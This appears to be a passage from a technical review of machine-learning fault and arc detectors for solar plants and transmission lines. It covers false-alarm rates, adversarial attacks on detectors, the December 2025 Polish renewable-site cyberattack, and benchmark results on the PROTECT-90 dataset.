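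In the Réunion benchmark, shading episodes made up 32.7% of the sample but only 2.83% of the original record. If the random forest kept its error rates on the full record, only about a quarter of its alarms would be real, compared with 85% in the sample. Since the researchers staged the faults, the share of real alarms on an ordinary roof would presumably be lower still.

### Arc detectors in commercial inverters

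False alarms matter more when the detector shuts down the inverter automatically, as the machine-learning arc detectors from Huawei and GoodWe do. The product standards for arc detection in solar systems are UL 1699B, which applies mainly in North America, and the international standard IEC 63027. Testing laboratories create arcs in a circuit to check that the device interrupts them. They also expose the device to ordinary electrical noise to check that it doesn't cause needless shutdowns, which the industry calls nuisance trips.

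A detector that made one decision every half second for ten hours a day would make 72,000 decisions a day, or about 26 million a year. To limit nuisance trips to one a year, it could raise only one false alarm in those 26 million decisions. A laboratory cannot confirm that rate by repeating a test a few hundred times. Conditions on one roof change very little from one half second to the next, so the variety of inverters, cables and panels in the test matters more than the number of runs. A detector could pass every test and still trip repeatedly at a site with an unusual source of noise.

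Missed arcs are harder to count than nuisance trips, because the inverter records a nuisance trip and the owner notices it, whereas a missed arc may leave no trace until it starts a fire.

The shutdown times and shipment figures that manufacturers advertise don't show how often their detectors are wrong. A buyer would learn more from the number of trips per thousand inverters per year and the share of those trips in which an inspector found an arc. The buyer would also want to know whether the manufacturer has retrained the network since certification.

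### Manipulated measurements

Published tests of deliberate attacks on solar fault detectors are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from wind turbines and from solar forecasting.

In *Cyber-attack resilient data-driven approaches for early fault prediction system for wind turbines*, Tusher, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested false data injection on models that predict a turbine fault 30 minutes ahead. They used 11 months of records from one 3 MW turbine off the coast of Ireland. They altered only the wind speed, raising 40% of the test readings by 40% to 80%, either in short runs or one at a time. These changes are crude and don't use the model's weights.

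According to the paper's summary, attacks reduced accuracy by up to 15% and recall by up to 28%, but the detailed results support only the accuracy figure. In the worst affected model, a long short-term memory network, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 80.2% and recall from 93.8% to 80.2%. XGBoost lost only about three points of accuracy. Under attack, recall was nearly always almost identical to accuracy, as it would be if the team had averaged it over faulty and normal cases. The recall figures may therefore not show how many faults the attacks concealed.

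Adversarial training restored the memory network's accuracy to about 94%. For XGBoost, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 96.3% to 99.0% when the changes were longer, but made no difference when they were isolated (96.2% before and 96.1% after). The paper's conclusion that XGBoost stays above 98.9% under severe attack is therefore true only for the longer changes.

Largely the same group attacked solar forecasts in *FEMUS-Nowcast* (Tusher, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that use photographs of the sky to predict solar power a short time ahead (nowcasting). The fast gradient sign method, at its strongest setting, increased the typical forecast error (root mean square error) 5 to 16 times. Adversarial training made the group's own model resistant to this and several related attacks without worsening its forecasts when it was not under attack. *Research on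 adversarial attack and defense of photovoltaic power prediction* (Zhou, 2025) also found that attacks sharply reduced forecast accuracy and that adversarial training helped.

These results make it likely that attackers could mislead a solar fault detector too, but they don't show how easily. A forecast can be wrong by any amount, while a fault detector's answer changes only when the input crosses a boundary. An attacker might also have to falsify several related measurements consistently. But a detector that compares output with sunlight depends heavily on one irradiance sensor, and a false reading from that sensor could hide a fault or trigger a false alarm. Checking its readings against those from neighbouring plants or satellites would guard against tampering and reveal a dirty sensor. A direct test could start with the public Réunion data and count false alarms and missed episodes separately.

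### One plant or a whole region

Misleading an advisory detector at one plant may waste the crew's time or let a fire start, but it doesn't threaten the regional grid. By comparison, the Blue Cut disturbance removed 1,178 MW, the full output of nearly 300,000 rooftop solar systems like the one on Réunion.

An attack becomes a regional problem if it affects many plants at once and automatic controls disconnect them or reduce their output. *Detecting Hidden Attackers in Photovoltaic Systems Using Machine Learning* (2022) judges that the effect on the grid would be severe if an attacker manipulated most of the connected solar systems or struck at peak demand. The paper considers an attacker who also sends back normal-looking measurements. A fault detector that relied on those measurements would raise no alarm.

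Learned arc detectors come closest to meeting these conditions, since thousands of inverters may run the same detector. Forecasts could also have regional effects, since grid operators use them to decide how much reserve to keep ready. But a sky camera covers only the area around one site, so an attacker would have to alter many camera feeds or the combined regional forecast to cause a large shortfall.

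## The December 2025 cyberattack on Polish wind and solar sites

On 29 December 2025, attackers sabotaged the equipment that connects about 30 Polish wind and solar farms to the grid. Network operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating power. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, published the most detailed account, *Energy Sector Incident Report*, a month later. Neither that report nor the team's later analysis mentions a machine-learning fault detector, but the attack is relevant to such detectors because it destroyed the kind of equipment that collects and carries their measurements.

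### What stopped and what kept running

Each farm feeds the grid through a substation, where a transformer raises the voltage to 110 kV. These substations usually have no staff on site. The distribution system operator, the company that runs the regional network, monitors and controls them remotely.

The attackers concentrated on the substations. In pv magazine's *Solar cyber threats expand, but inverters still stay in the crosshairs* (2026), Jay Johnson of the security firm DERSec calls it surprising that they left the inverters untouched. The attackers ran a wiper, software that destroys data, on some substation computers and disabled other devices by corrupting or deleting their stored programs. The network operators could then no longer monitor or control the farms. The farms' owners couldn't log in either, according to pv magazine Deutschland's *Cyberhygiene wird verpflichtend* (2026),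 and at first the problem looked like an ordinary IT failure.

PSE, the operator of Poland's transmission grid, found no effect on the system's stability. CERT Polska thinks that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation at the farms, but that even losing all 30 would not have destabilised the grid at the time. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026) gives a second-hand estimate of 1.2 GW for their combined capacity, about as much generation as the Blue Cut disturbance removed. This figure is an upper limit on the generation that could have been lost, since solar farms produce little in late December.

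The same attackers struck a manufacturer and two combined heat and power plants that day. At the larger plant, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, security software stopped a wiper that had already started on more than 100 computers. The software used a very simple written rule, raising an alarm as soon as a program changed its decoy files. At the smaller plant, the attackers stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff restored both quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces the attack on the smaller plant back to one of the wind farms.

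SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026) reports that the UK and the EU have since attributed the operation to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. The only machine learning in CERT Polska's account is the attackers' probable use of a language model to write much of the wiper used against the manufacturer, including a shortcut intended to speed up overwriting files that made the wiper slower.

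### Where a detector's data could have stopped

Measurements from a renewable site pass through several devices on their way to a control room, and the attackers damaged most of them.

| Equipment | Normal function | Effect of the attack | Consequence for a learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote terminal unit (RTU) | Sends readings to the network operator and carries out its commands | Failed, which cut contact with the operator | A detector in the control room gets no readings |
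| Serial device servers | Connect older equipment to the site's network | Lost their settings and became unreachable | Readings that travel through them stop |
| Remote-access gateway | Lets owners and service firms log in | Lost its settings | Nobody can check or update the detector remotely |
| Local operator display | Shows the state of the substation | Lost its data at some sites | Alarms may not appear on site |
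| Protection relays | Detect faults and isolate them | Shut down in two cases and could not restart | A detector inside the relay stops |
| Inverters | Convert direct current to alternating current | None | A detector inside the inverter keeps working |

An advisory detector is most exposed at the RTU, because readings from many instruments pass through it. In pv magazine's *Solar and the cyber winter* (2026), the security researcher Roberto Setola describes the RTU as the device that collects data from inverters, sensors and meters. He says that losing one RTU makes no difference to the balance of the grid, but losing 100 at once would be significant.

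An arc detector like Huawei's would have fared better because it works inside the inverter and needs no outside connection, but its alarm might not have reached the owner.

The two relay cases were potentially the most dangerous because backup protection would have had to clear any short circuit on the equipment these relays protected. This would have been true whether the relays used hand-written or machine-learned rules.

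Even a detector that still worked would have been less useful. An operator who receives a fault alarm from an unstaffed substation can normally open a breaker remotely, but if the RTU isn't working, someone has to drive there. On 29 December, about 30 sites in Poland were in this condition, and the country was having snowstorms.

### Missing, frozen and false readings

A fault detector needs a rule for what to do when it stops receiving readings. The safest output is "no valid data", but a classifier can give that answer only if its designers included it. If they fill gaps with zeros, a solar detector may receive a current reading of zero while a working irradiance sensor still shows full sun, and report a broken connection. If every reading drops to zero, the data look like night and the detector may report normal operation. Tests with scattered gaps, such as the 15% of values deleted from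 laboratory solar recordings, are a poor guide to how a control-room detector will behave when a dead RTU leaves it with no data at all.

Frozen readings are harder to notice. Some monitoring software keeps displaying the last value it received. If a farm's readings freeze at one o'clock on a sunny afternoon and a string fails at two, the detector keeps classifying the readings from one o'clock, when the panels were healthy, and misses the fault. If only the electrical current readings freeze and a cloud then halves the sunlight, the panels seem to produce twice what they should. A detector trained only on genuine faults has no examples of that combination in its training data, so its output is hard to predict. Checking each reading's timestamp before running the model would catch both cases.

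When an attacker alters data, the readings still arrive on time but are wrong. According to pv magazine's *Cyber threats for PV* (2026), an attacker who intercepts a plant's communications could use false data to hide faults or cause needless shutdowns. CERT Polska reports no falsified measurements in the Polish attack. Falsification can't be ruled out, because the attackers erased many of the logs, but they did not need it to achieve their apparent aim, since they destroyed the devices.

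If the attack destroys the device that runs the detector, the owner has to rebuild both. At the smaller heat and power plant, staff reloaded the controllers from backups, which shortened the outage. For a machine-learning detector, the backup would have to include the model's weights, the code that computes its features and the threshold at which it trips. An outdated copy could bring back old errors, as the 2024 inverter firmware update did.

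Detectors that command equipment raise a more serious problem, because their designers have to decide whether a loss of data should cause a trip. If it does, an attacker who can only cut communications can also shut down generation, and could do so at every site at once if they all follow the same rule. The Polish farms kept running because their generation didn't depend on the communications link. If a loss of data doesn't cause a trip, the detector misses any fault that occurs during the outage. Not tripping is usually better at a generating site, provided that independent local protection is still working, but neither choice is safe if the same attack has also disabled the relays.

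### Would an attacker bother with a perturbation?

The attackers who hit the Polish sites could deprive a fault detector of data without knowing anything about the detector. Fooling it with a finely tuned perturbation requires knowledge of the model and control over its inputs, and an attacker with that much access can usually break the equipment directly.

Attackers can also break communications at many sites at once. CERT Polska found signs that the attackers had at least partly automated the destruction within each substation. Perturbations that fool a detector at one site might also work at others with the same model, but equipment and electrical conditions differ between sites, so an attacker would probably have to check them site by site. For these reasons, a crude loss of communications looks like the likelier threat to a learned detector today, though one attack can't establish how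 much likelier.

However, published incidents overrepresent crude attacks because people notice them. An attacker who falsified readings well might never appear in a report like CERT Polska's. Destroying equipment also uses up access that may have taken months to gain, whereas falsifying readings leaves the equipment intact for a later attack. An attacker who wanted to wear out a transformer, or to trip plants on the coldest evening of the year, would have good reason to avoid detection.

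Someone, possibly the group behind the December attacks, explored the larger heat and power plant's network between March and July 2025. At the smaller plant, the attackers studied the network for a week before acting, and on Christmas Day they connected to three industrial controllers for a purpose that CERT Polska could not determine. Staff there did not recognise the sabotage at first. Maintenance work was under way, so they assumed that a contractor had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks on the day of the stoppage.

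This is evidence against treating crude attacks as the only practical danger, but a more patient attacker wouldn't necessarily use perturbations. They could replay old healthy readings or suppress the detector's alarms, neither of which requires the model's weights. Tests of a learned detector should therefore start with lost, frozen and replayed data and then go on to perturbations, particularly if the detector can open a breaker.

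### Later assessments

SektorCERT, the Danish energy sector's cybersecurity organisation, examined the Polish attack in a November 2026 report. According to Evertiq's *Solceller kan bli hackarnas väg in i elnätet* (2026), the report identifies solar installations, especially small private ones, as a possible weak point. Jørgen Christensen of the trade association Green Power Denmark considers large Danish plants well protected but worries about small ones, whose security depends on private owners and associations. A 2025 Danish law sets cybersecurity requirements only for those who handle more than 25 MW.

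Christensen also argues that the attackers in Poland exploited smaller installations. These sites were small compared with a conventional power station, but larger than rooftop systems. If ThaiCERT's estimate is right, the 30 sites averaged 40 MW, which is above the Danish threshold. The attack is therefore better evidence about medium-sized farms than about household solar panels.

Brian Vad Mathiesen, a professor of energy planning at Aalborg University, says in Dagens PS's *Solcellerna på taket kan vara hackarens väg in* that control of enough solar systems at once could cause local power cuts, depending heavily on where the systems are. He thinks an attack on private systems is unlikely to cause a nationwide blackout.

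For rooftop solar, the greater concern is the online services that manufacturers use to monitor and update their inverters. Watson's *Die unterschätzte Blackout-Gefahr durch unsichere Solaranlagen* reports that a Swiss institute found over 50 vulnerabilities in the 11 inverters and energy managers it tested, but considered dependence on a few manufacturers' online services a bigger risk than the devices themselves. Four companies supplied about 80% of the inverters installed in Switzerland in 2025. If a manufacturer also distributes machine-learning fault detectors through its online service, an intruder in that service could replace the detector in thousands of inverters.

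Clubic's *Des pirates pourraient éteindre des milliers de panneaux solaires à distance* reports that a European expert group also rates an attack through these services as high-risk. The group compares the power an attacker could control with the 3,000 MW that the continental grid keeps in reserve for a sudden loss of generation. The Polish farms' estimated capacity is 40% of that reserve.

These assessments concern what attackers could do. SEIA, the US solar trade association, says in *Cybersecurity Priorities for America's Solar & Storage Industry* that solar and storage still account for a very small share of attacks on the energy sector. SEIA has an interest in making this claim, but the Polish case doesn't contradict it.

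### Protective measures

Enough solar systems are exposed to the internet to justify basic precautions. In October 2026, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the company Modat reported that anyone could reach parts of 7,942 European solar systems over the internet. According to PV Tech's *Researchers find almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to internet cyberattacks*, visitors could in some cases have controlled an entire solar park. The researchers advise owners to take administration pages off the internet.

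CERT Polska bases its advice on how the attackers moved from a wind farm to a heat and power plant. It recommends that plants treat the private mobile networks they share with grid operators as no safer than the internet unless they can verify the protection. Devices on such a network should be able to contact one another only where there is a defined need, and plants should allow only the connections they require, watch for unusual traffic and keep central logs. These logs would also help engineers determine whether a detector had received genuine readings before it made a mistake, even if an attacker wiped the device.

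Poland is now trying to apply common requirements across many owners. On 12 November 2026, the energy ministry recommended that grid operators include cybersecurity in their rules and in their agreements with renewable and storage operators, according to pv magazine's *Poland pushes for cybersecurity requirements for renewables grid connections* (2026). One proposed measure is to use only hardware and software that still receive support. On 30 October, the ministry and PSE had agreed to create CSIRT Energia, a response team for the energy sector. Spider's Web's *Wyłączyli prąd, włamali się do ciepłowni* (2026) reports that the ministry oversees the cybersecurity of nearly 1,200 organisations in the sector but has not announced when the team will start work.

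A team like this could connect events that look harmless individually. CERT Polska urges companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. It would be worth reporting when a machine-learning detector suddenly raises many alarms or goes silent, for the same reason.

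## Testing learned line protection on a public benchmark

Testing a learned detector with lost, late or noisy measurements requires recordings of faults, and few utilities publish theirs. Most researchers have simulated their own faults and kept the data private, so others could not check or compare the results. Since July 2026, researchers have been able to use PROTECT-90, a public set of simulated faults on high-voltage lines. In tests on it, detectors with almost identical headline scores differed more than a hundredfold in how often they missed a fault.

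### Nine thousand simulated faults

*PROTECT-90* (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2026) describes a small 90 kV grid with three substations in a row. Two parallel lines connect the first substation to the second, and another two connect the second to the third. The simulation records three voltages and three currents at both ends of each line, which gives eight relay positions and 48 channels. Each of the 9,022 episodes lasts one second and contains one short circuit. The recordings have 6,400 samples a second, or 128 per 50 Hz cycle.

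The team randomly varied the conditions within published limits. Lines were 10 to 60 km long, faults could occur anywhere along them, and fault resistance was between 0.1 and 10 ohms. One line of each parallel pair was out of service in about half the episodes. The outside grids feeding the lines were mostly weak, to imitate a future with more inverters and smaller fault currents.

The simulation exports the true voltages and currents, without the instrument-transformer errors that would affect a relay's measurements. Every episode in PROTECT-90 contains a fault, and none includes harmless events such as the current surge when an operator switches on a transformer. Such events are a classic cause of false trips. Researchers can count false trips only in the quiet period before a fault and in the period after it has cleared.

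### Whole episodes and a cap on false trips

In November 2026, Oelhaf and colleagues used the dataset to compare three learned detectors. Each detector makes a decision every 2.5 milliseconds from the latest 20 milliseconds of measurements. Neighbouring windows therefore share 112 of their 128 samples, and one episode yields almost 400 windows. As with the solar recordings, a random split of the windows would have let a detector score well by recognising the episode from its line length and load.

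They therefore divided the episodes into five groups without splitting any episode. They trained each detector on four groups and tested it on the fifth, rotating the groups until each had served as the test set. They repeated this with three random starting points, for a total of 15 runs per detector.

Within each training set, they reserved 15% of the episodes for choosing the threshold. As described in the first section, they took the one with the fewest missed trips under a cap on false trips of 0.1% of fault-free windows. (A "trip" here is only a positive output from the detector, since the simulation contains no breaker logic.)

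The rule makes the comparison fair because every detector has the same cap on its false-trip rate, but it doesn't guarantee that a detector will stay within the cap on new data. The false-trip rate on the test episodes exceeded the cap in 17 of the 60 runs, which included 15 runs of a conventional reference. The highest rate was 1.9 times the cap, though each detector's average stayed below it. An engineer who had to guarantee a limit would need a stricter threshold than the one derived from the reserved episodes.

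### Nearly equal scores, very different misses

Researchers often rate detectors by their AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of faults detected against the share of fault-free windows flagged as faults, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fault window a higher score than a randomly chosen fault-free one. A perfect detector has an AUC-ROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

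All three learned detectors scored above 0.999. The table compares them at the same cap on false trips. "Onset" means the first window that ends after the fault begins, which may contain only a millisecond or two of the fault. "Developed fault" means the windows after that.

| Detector | AUC-ROC | Missed, developed fault | Missed, onset | Median delay | 95% of delays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
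| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.99999 | 0.007% | 2.1% | 1.3 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Convolutional network | 0.99970 | 0.008% | 10.8% | 1.5 ms | 3.0 ms |
| Logistic regression | 0.99931 | 1.99% | 29.3% | 1.8 ms | 14.0 ms |
| Conventional starter | 0.96966 | 38.3% | 99.97% | 10.2 ms | 20.7 ms |

Logistic regression missed about 280 times as many developed-fault windows as the boosted trees, although the two models' AUC-ROC values differ by only 0.0007. This can happen because the AUC-ROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no protection engineer would accept. Suppose that 2% of fault windows score lower than 3.5% of the fault-free windows, and that every other pair of windows is in the right order. The AUC-ROC is then 1 − 0.02 × 0.035 = 0.9993, but a 0.1% cap on false alarms forces the threshold above 99.9% of the fault-free windows, so the detector misses the entire 2%.

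The two better detectors are almost equal on developed faults but differ fivefold at onset. For them, an onset miss usually delays detection by only a few milliseconds, because the next decision follows 2.5 milliseconds later. In 11.1% of the episodes in which it signalled a fault, logistic regression later withdrew the signal while the fault was still present, compared with 0.31% for the trees and 0.17% for the convolutional network. These withdrawals would matter in a relay that waits for several positive results in a row before it trips.

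The delays exclude the time needed for signal filtering, communication, computing and operating the breaker. Computing adds little time. In *One-Cycle Fault Classification and Faulted-Line Identification on the PROTECT-90 Dataset*, Abukhousa, Qwbaiban and colleagues (2026) measured about 0.5 milliseconds per decision for a similar small neural network on an ordinary processor.

The conventional starter's poor result is weak evidence against conventional relays. The starter responds only to an imbalance between the currents in the three conductors, so it can hardly detect a short circuit that affects all three equally. It missed 98.6% of developed-fault windows in those cases, compared with 7.4% when one conductor was shorted to ground. Oelhaf and colleagues call it a deliberately limited reference, and a complete line relay would combine it with functions that detect such faults.

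### From windows to episodes

After a fault had cleared, the boosted trees gave a false signal in 0.138% of windows, or about one in 725. Yet 11.3% of episodes contained at least one such signal. The two figures are compatible because an episode has many windows, and each is another chance to make an error. If 200 windows followed the clearing of a fault and errors in them were independent, the probability of at least one false signal would be

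1 − (1 − 0.00138)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.24

or about 24%. (The average number of such windows works out at nearer 160, which would give about 20%.) The observed share is roughly half of that, so the errors cluster. An affected episode had about two false windows on average, as one would expect when neighbouring windows share most of their samples. Oelhaf and colleagues think that transients left over from the fault cause them.

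False signals were more clustered before the fault. The trees gave them in 0.011% of episodes, or about one of the 9,022, but in 0.006% of all windows more than 40 milliseconds before a fault, which is far too many for an isolated error in one episode. The figures are consistent with the trees signalling a fault almost continuously in a single episode before one had occurred, presumably because of an unusual combination of load and line data.

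The two patterns need different remedies. A relay that waited for three positive results in a row would ignore many of the brief signals after clearing, but it would delay tripping by 5 milliseconds and would still trip on a continuous false signal. False signals after clearing also come at a bad time, because the grid may have just lost a line to the real fault and be less able to withstand losing another.

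A stricter cap reduces false signals but increases missed faults, as the next table shows. In the table, "Episodes" is the share of episodes with a false signal after clearing.

| Cap on false trips | Trees: missed | Trees: episodes | Convolutional: missed | Convolutional: episodes | Logistic: missed | Logistic: episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.007% | 11.3% | 0.008% | 12.7% | 1.99% | 16.8% |
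| 0.01% | 0.195% | 1.6% | 0.039% | 2.1% | 16.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.001% | 1.58% | 0.2% | 3.13% | 0.3% | 45.9% | 0.3% |

The best detector depends on the cap on false windows. At 0.01%, the convolutional network missed a fifth as many windows as the trees, while at 0.001% it missed twice as many. The 0.001% result is the least certain because its thresholds allowed at most three false windows out of about 320,000.

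The rule also uses its whole allowance, even when the gain is slight. If Oelhaf and colleagues had set the trees' threshold where the two error rates were equal, false signals would have affected 4.7% of episodes instead of 11.3%, and the share of missed windows would have risen only from 0.007% to 0.031%. That trade-off looks better for most lines.

### Losing a phase, a sensor type or a substation

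A December 2025 study, *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, used the same simulated faults to test small neural networks on two other tasks, identifying the type of fault and estimating its position along the line. With all 48 channels, the network for fault type had an F1-score of 0.99, and the one for position had an average error of 7.8% of the line's length.

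| Missing data | Fault-type F1 | Location error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 7.8% |
| All voltages | 0.99 | 13.4% |
| All currents | 0.99 | 20.6% |
| One phase (one of the three conductors) | 0.85–0.87 | about 9.8% |
| The middle substation | about 0.99 | 15.9% |

Losing the 16 channels of one phase impaired fault-type classification, while losing all 24 currents had almost no effect. The fault type depends on which conductors are involved, and voltages and currents both carry that information, so either can replace the other. If a whole phase is missing, the network has to infer from the other two whether the third was involved in the fault.

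What plant or grid operators can conclude from these figures depends on whether the team retrained the networks on the reduced data. The paper doesn't state this outright, but the results strongly suggest that the team did, at least for most of the tests. One test lowered the sampling rate from 6,400 to 100 samples a second, which leaves 5 time steps in a 50-millisecond window instead of 320. A network with a fixed number of inputs could not take such data unless the team retrained it or filled the gaps. Fault-type scores also changed by less than 0.1% when all voltages or all currents were missing, which is unlikely for a network that lost half its inputs without retraining.

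The table therefore probably shows how much information the remaining sensors contain. A network already in service that was trained on 48 working channels could do considerably worse when one channel fails.

In *Understanding the Limits of Snapshot-Based Fault Diagnosis in Distribution Networks*, Phung, Le and Nguyen (2026) classified faults on distribution feeders from voltages at only three places. In one test, losing a single sensor lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. In another, a test of changed conditions, it lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 8.3 points, depending on the feeder. They don't explain the discrepancy, but they most likely retrained the classifier on the two remaining sensors in the first test and left it unchanged in the second. If so, a sudden sensor loss lowers accuracy at least five times as much as one the classifier has been trained for. With two of the three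 sensors gone, average accuracy fell to between 68% and 80%.

Retraining cannot restore information that the remaining sensors never measured. Abukhousa and colleagues fitted separate networks to different sets of PROTECT-90 channels and asked which of the four lines had the fault. With all currents and no voltages, the network was right every time in 1,230 test episodes. With voltages alone, it was right in only 53%, and a second type of network did no better. Parallel lines share the same substations at both ends, so the voltages there look much the same whichever line is faulty. (Abukhousa and colleagues describe 53% as near chance, but always naming the most common line would be right only about 35% of the time.)

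A relay normally measures only its own end of one line. With the six channels from one position, the network correctly identified the faulted line in 65% of cases and the type of fault in 99%. The near-perfect scores for identifying the line therefore depend on a central computer that receives synchronised data from the whole grid. If communication fails, that computer may still be able to identify the type of fault, such as contact between two conductors, but not which line to disconnect.

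### Noise, saturation and a conventional locator

In their August 2026 paper on an evaluation framework, Oelhaf and colleagues tested the more realistic case. They trained models on clean data and damaged only the test data, as happens when a system calibrated in good conditions later meets bad ones. They used 20-millisecond windows and added three problems:

- **Noise.** At the strongest setting, 10 decibels, random noise was about a third as large as the signal.
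- **Saturation.** The magnetic core of a current transformer can't follow a very large current, so its output flattens at the peaks. The team imitated this by cutting off each current at 30% of its true peak.
- **Timing errors.** They shifted the data from different relays against one another by up to four samples, or about 0.6 milliseconds.

| Problem at its most severe | Neural network: fault-type F1 | Boosted trees: fault-type F1 | Neural network: location error | Boosted trees: location error |
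|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.745 | 10.2% | 14.8% |
| Noise | 0.982 | 0.274 | 12.6% | 15.8% |
| Saturation | 0.959 | 0.534 | 24.4% | 20.6% |
| Timing errors | 0.983 | 0.682 | 15.1% | 15.3% |

The neural network located faults more accurately than the boosted trees on clean data, but less accurately under saturation. It classified fault types accurately throughout, whereas noise severely reduced the boosted trees' accuracy on that task. A model's score on clean data therefore poorly predicted how well it would handle bad measurements, and neither model was more robust on both tasks.

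Saturation deserves the most attention because it tends to occur during the strongest faults. The test imitated it with a crude cut-off, whereas real saturation distorts the wave unevenly and changes from cycle to cycle. The results therefore show that saturation can be a serious problem, but not how serious it would be on a particular line.

The framework study also compared the learned locators with a conventional method that uses both ends of a line. Let V₁ and I₁ be the voltage and current at one end, V₂ and I₂ those at the other, and Z the impedance of the whole line. At the fault, a fraction d of the way along, the voltage calculated from either end must be the same. In simplified form:

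V₁ − dZI₁ = V₂ − (1 − d)ZI₂

Solving for d gives the position:

d = (V₁ − V₂ + ZI₂) / (Z(I₁ + I₂))

On clean 20-millisecond windows, this method had an average error of 5.4%, compared with 10.2% for the neural network. When it made one estimate per fault, after the current had settled, its error was 2.7%. On a 40 km line, the difference between 10.2% and 2.7% is about 3 km of line for a repair crew to search. When the neural network could use only the same two relays, its error rose to 19.7%.

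Oelhaf and colleagues gave the conventional method the line's true impedance, along with the identity of the faulty line and the fault type, while the learned models had only waveforms. Utilities know their lines' impedances at least approximately, so the conventional method would keep part of this advantage in practice. The team did not run it on noisy or saturated data, where its lead might shrink. On clean data, though, these results do not justify replacing the formula with a learned model. Even a pretrained network with about 341 million parameters only reduced the learned models' error to 8.9%, and it needed 50 milliseconds of data.

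### Weak faults and heavier loads

PROTECT-90 covers fault resistances only up to 10 ohms, and missed trips were already most common at the upper end of that range. Phung and colleagues went up to 100 ohms. They simulated about 9,000 faults on each of three standard feeders, with 13, 34 and 123 nodes. They then trained classifiers to identify the type of fault from one phasor before the fault and one during it. A phasor gives the magnitude and angle of a voltage wave.

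At high resistance, the dip in voltage at a sensor is roughly κ/R, where R is the fault's resistance and κ depends on the grid between the fault and the sensor. Ten times the resistance produces a tenth of the dip. Phung and colleagues consider a difference detectable if it is at least three times the typical error in the measured dip, which is √2 times the error σ of one voltage reading. The highest resistance at which a sensor is useful is therefore roughly

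R* = κ / (3√2 σ)

A device that just meets the usual 1% accuracy class has a σ of about 0.33%. If κ is 0.5 ohms, for example, R* is about 36 ohms. The best sensors for distribution grids have a σ of about 0.02%, which raises R* to nearly 600 ohms.

In the simulations of the 13-node feeder, with three sensors of the 1% class, the classifier correctly identified at least 98% of faults below 1 ohm but only 66% of those between 32 and 100 ohms. Without measurement error, it correctly identified 99.7% of the weakest faults. Several types of tree-based model had accuracies within a percentage point of one another. Better sensors would therefore help more than a more elaborate model.

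Phung and colleagues also tested classifiers in conditions that differed from their training:

| Test | 13-node feeder | 34-node feeder | 123-node feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 92.0% | 96.5% | 90.0% |
| Trained at low load, tested at high load | 89.7% | 95.3% | 87.2% |
| Trained with very accurate sensors, tested with 1% sensors | 88.0% | 95.8% | 86.2% |

Heavier load reduced performance by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Unexpected noise reduced it by about 4 points on two of the feeders, so Phung and colleagues advise training with the highest noise level a utility expects in service. The microgrid tests by Martinsen and colleagues were consistent with this.

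The classifier could also return no answer when its confidence was low. This happened in 4% to 16% of cases, mostly high-resistance faults, and raised accuracy on the rest to 99%. That suits a tool that advises staff, because they can examine the unanswered cases with a slower method. A relay would need a backup that can detect such weak faults within the relay's time limit.

### Seven things a study has to report

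Results like these are hard to compare because teams differ in many choices besides the model. In their framework paper, Oelhaf and colleagues group these choices under seven headings and ask researchers to report all of them in every study. The examples in the table come from the paper's tests on PROTECT-90, and the location figures are again averages in per cent of line length.

| Part | What to report | Example of why it matters |
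|---|---|---|
| Protection objective | The task: detecting, classifying or locating faults | The same type of network was almost perfect at naming faults but had a 10.2% error in locating them |
| Physical system | The grid, the range of faults and the source of the data | Trained on lower resistances, the trees had a location error of 16.8% on the highest fifth, up from 14.8% |
| Measurements | Which sensors the model uses, and whether their clocks agree | With one relay position instead of eight, the network's location error rose to 22.2% |
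| Timing | The length of the window and the time allowed for a decision | A conventional locator at one end of a line had an error of 41.9% after 20 ms and 10.9% after 50 ms |
| Targets and valid samples | How the team labelled windows and which ones it left out | In 89.7% of windows no fault began, so a program that always gave that answer would be 89.7% accurate |
| Training and validation | How the team split the data and tuned the models | Changing one setting raised the trees' fault-type F1 from 0.745 to 0.967 |
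| Outputs | Errors by type and condition, robustness and speed | The network raised 3 false signals in 117,286 pre-fault windows, but none of those windows contained a harmless disturbance |

The sixth row also shows that the boosted trees did poorly on fault types partly because of their default settings, so the noise results don't necessarily apply to boosted trees in general.

Phung and colleagues welcome the requirement to report measurement quality but object that the framework describes noise only by the waveform's signal-to-noise ratio. The same ratio can produce very different phasor errors, depending on the length of waveform the device uses to calculate the phasor. They propose stating the error as an accuracy class, which a buyer can look up for a real device. They found that many researchers misread the 1% class limit as an average error and so simulate sensors that would fail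 the standard more than half the time. The objection is sound, and the framework could accommodate it under its third heading.

The 2025 scoping review by Oelhaf and colleagues shows why a list like this is needed. They started from 603 database records, kept 97 studies after screening, and added 22 found by hand. Few of these 119 studies, published between 2020 and 2024, used real-world data, and 82.5% gave no access to their data. Only two (1.7%) released their code or models, and more than half did not report the sampling frequency. A utility that wanted to repeat one of these tests on its own lines would usually have had no data or code to start from.

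PROTECT-90 and the framework's code are public, so practice may have improved since the review's cut-off. However, the same research group produced the dataset, the framework, the review and most of the results on the dataset, which is partly why Abukhousa and colleagues' independent study is valuable. A complete report under the seven headings would make a supplier's claims easier to check, but it wouldn't replace the type tests that conventional relays undergo.

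### Harmless disturbances, field data and attackers

PROTECT-90's lack of harmless disturbances matters more for some detectors than others. The boosted trees in the November assessment rely partly on sudden changes between samples and on high-frequency energy. Switching a line or energising a transformer produces both, so these features could cause false trips that tests on PROTECT-90 would not reveal. Oelhaf and colleagues say this needs separate validation, and they have begun to study recordings from real transmission lines, which include such events.

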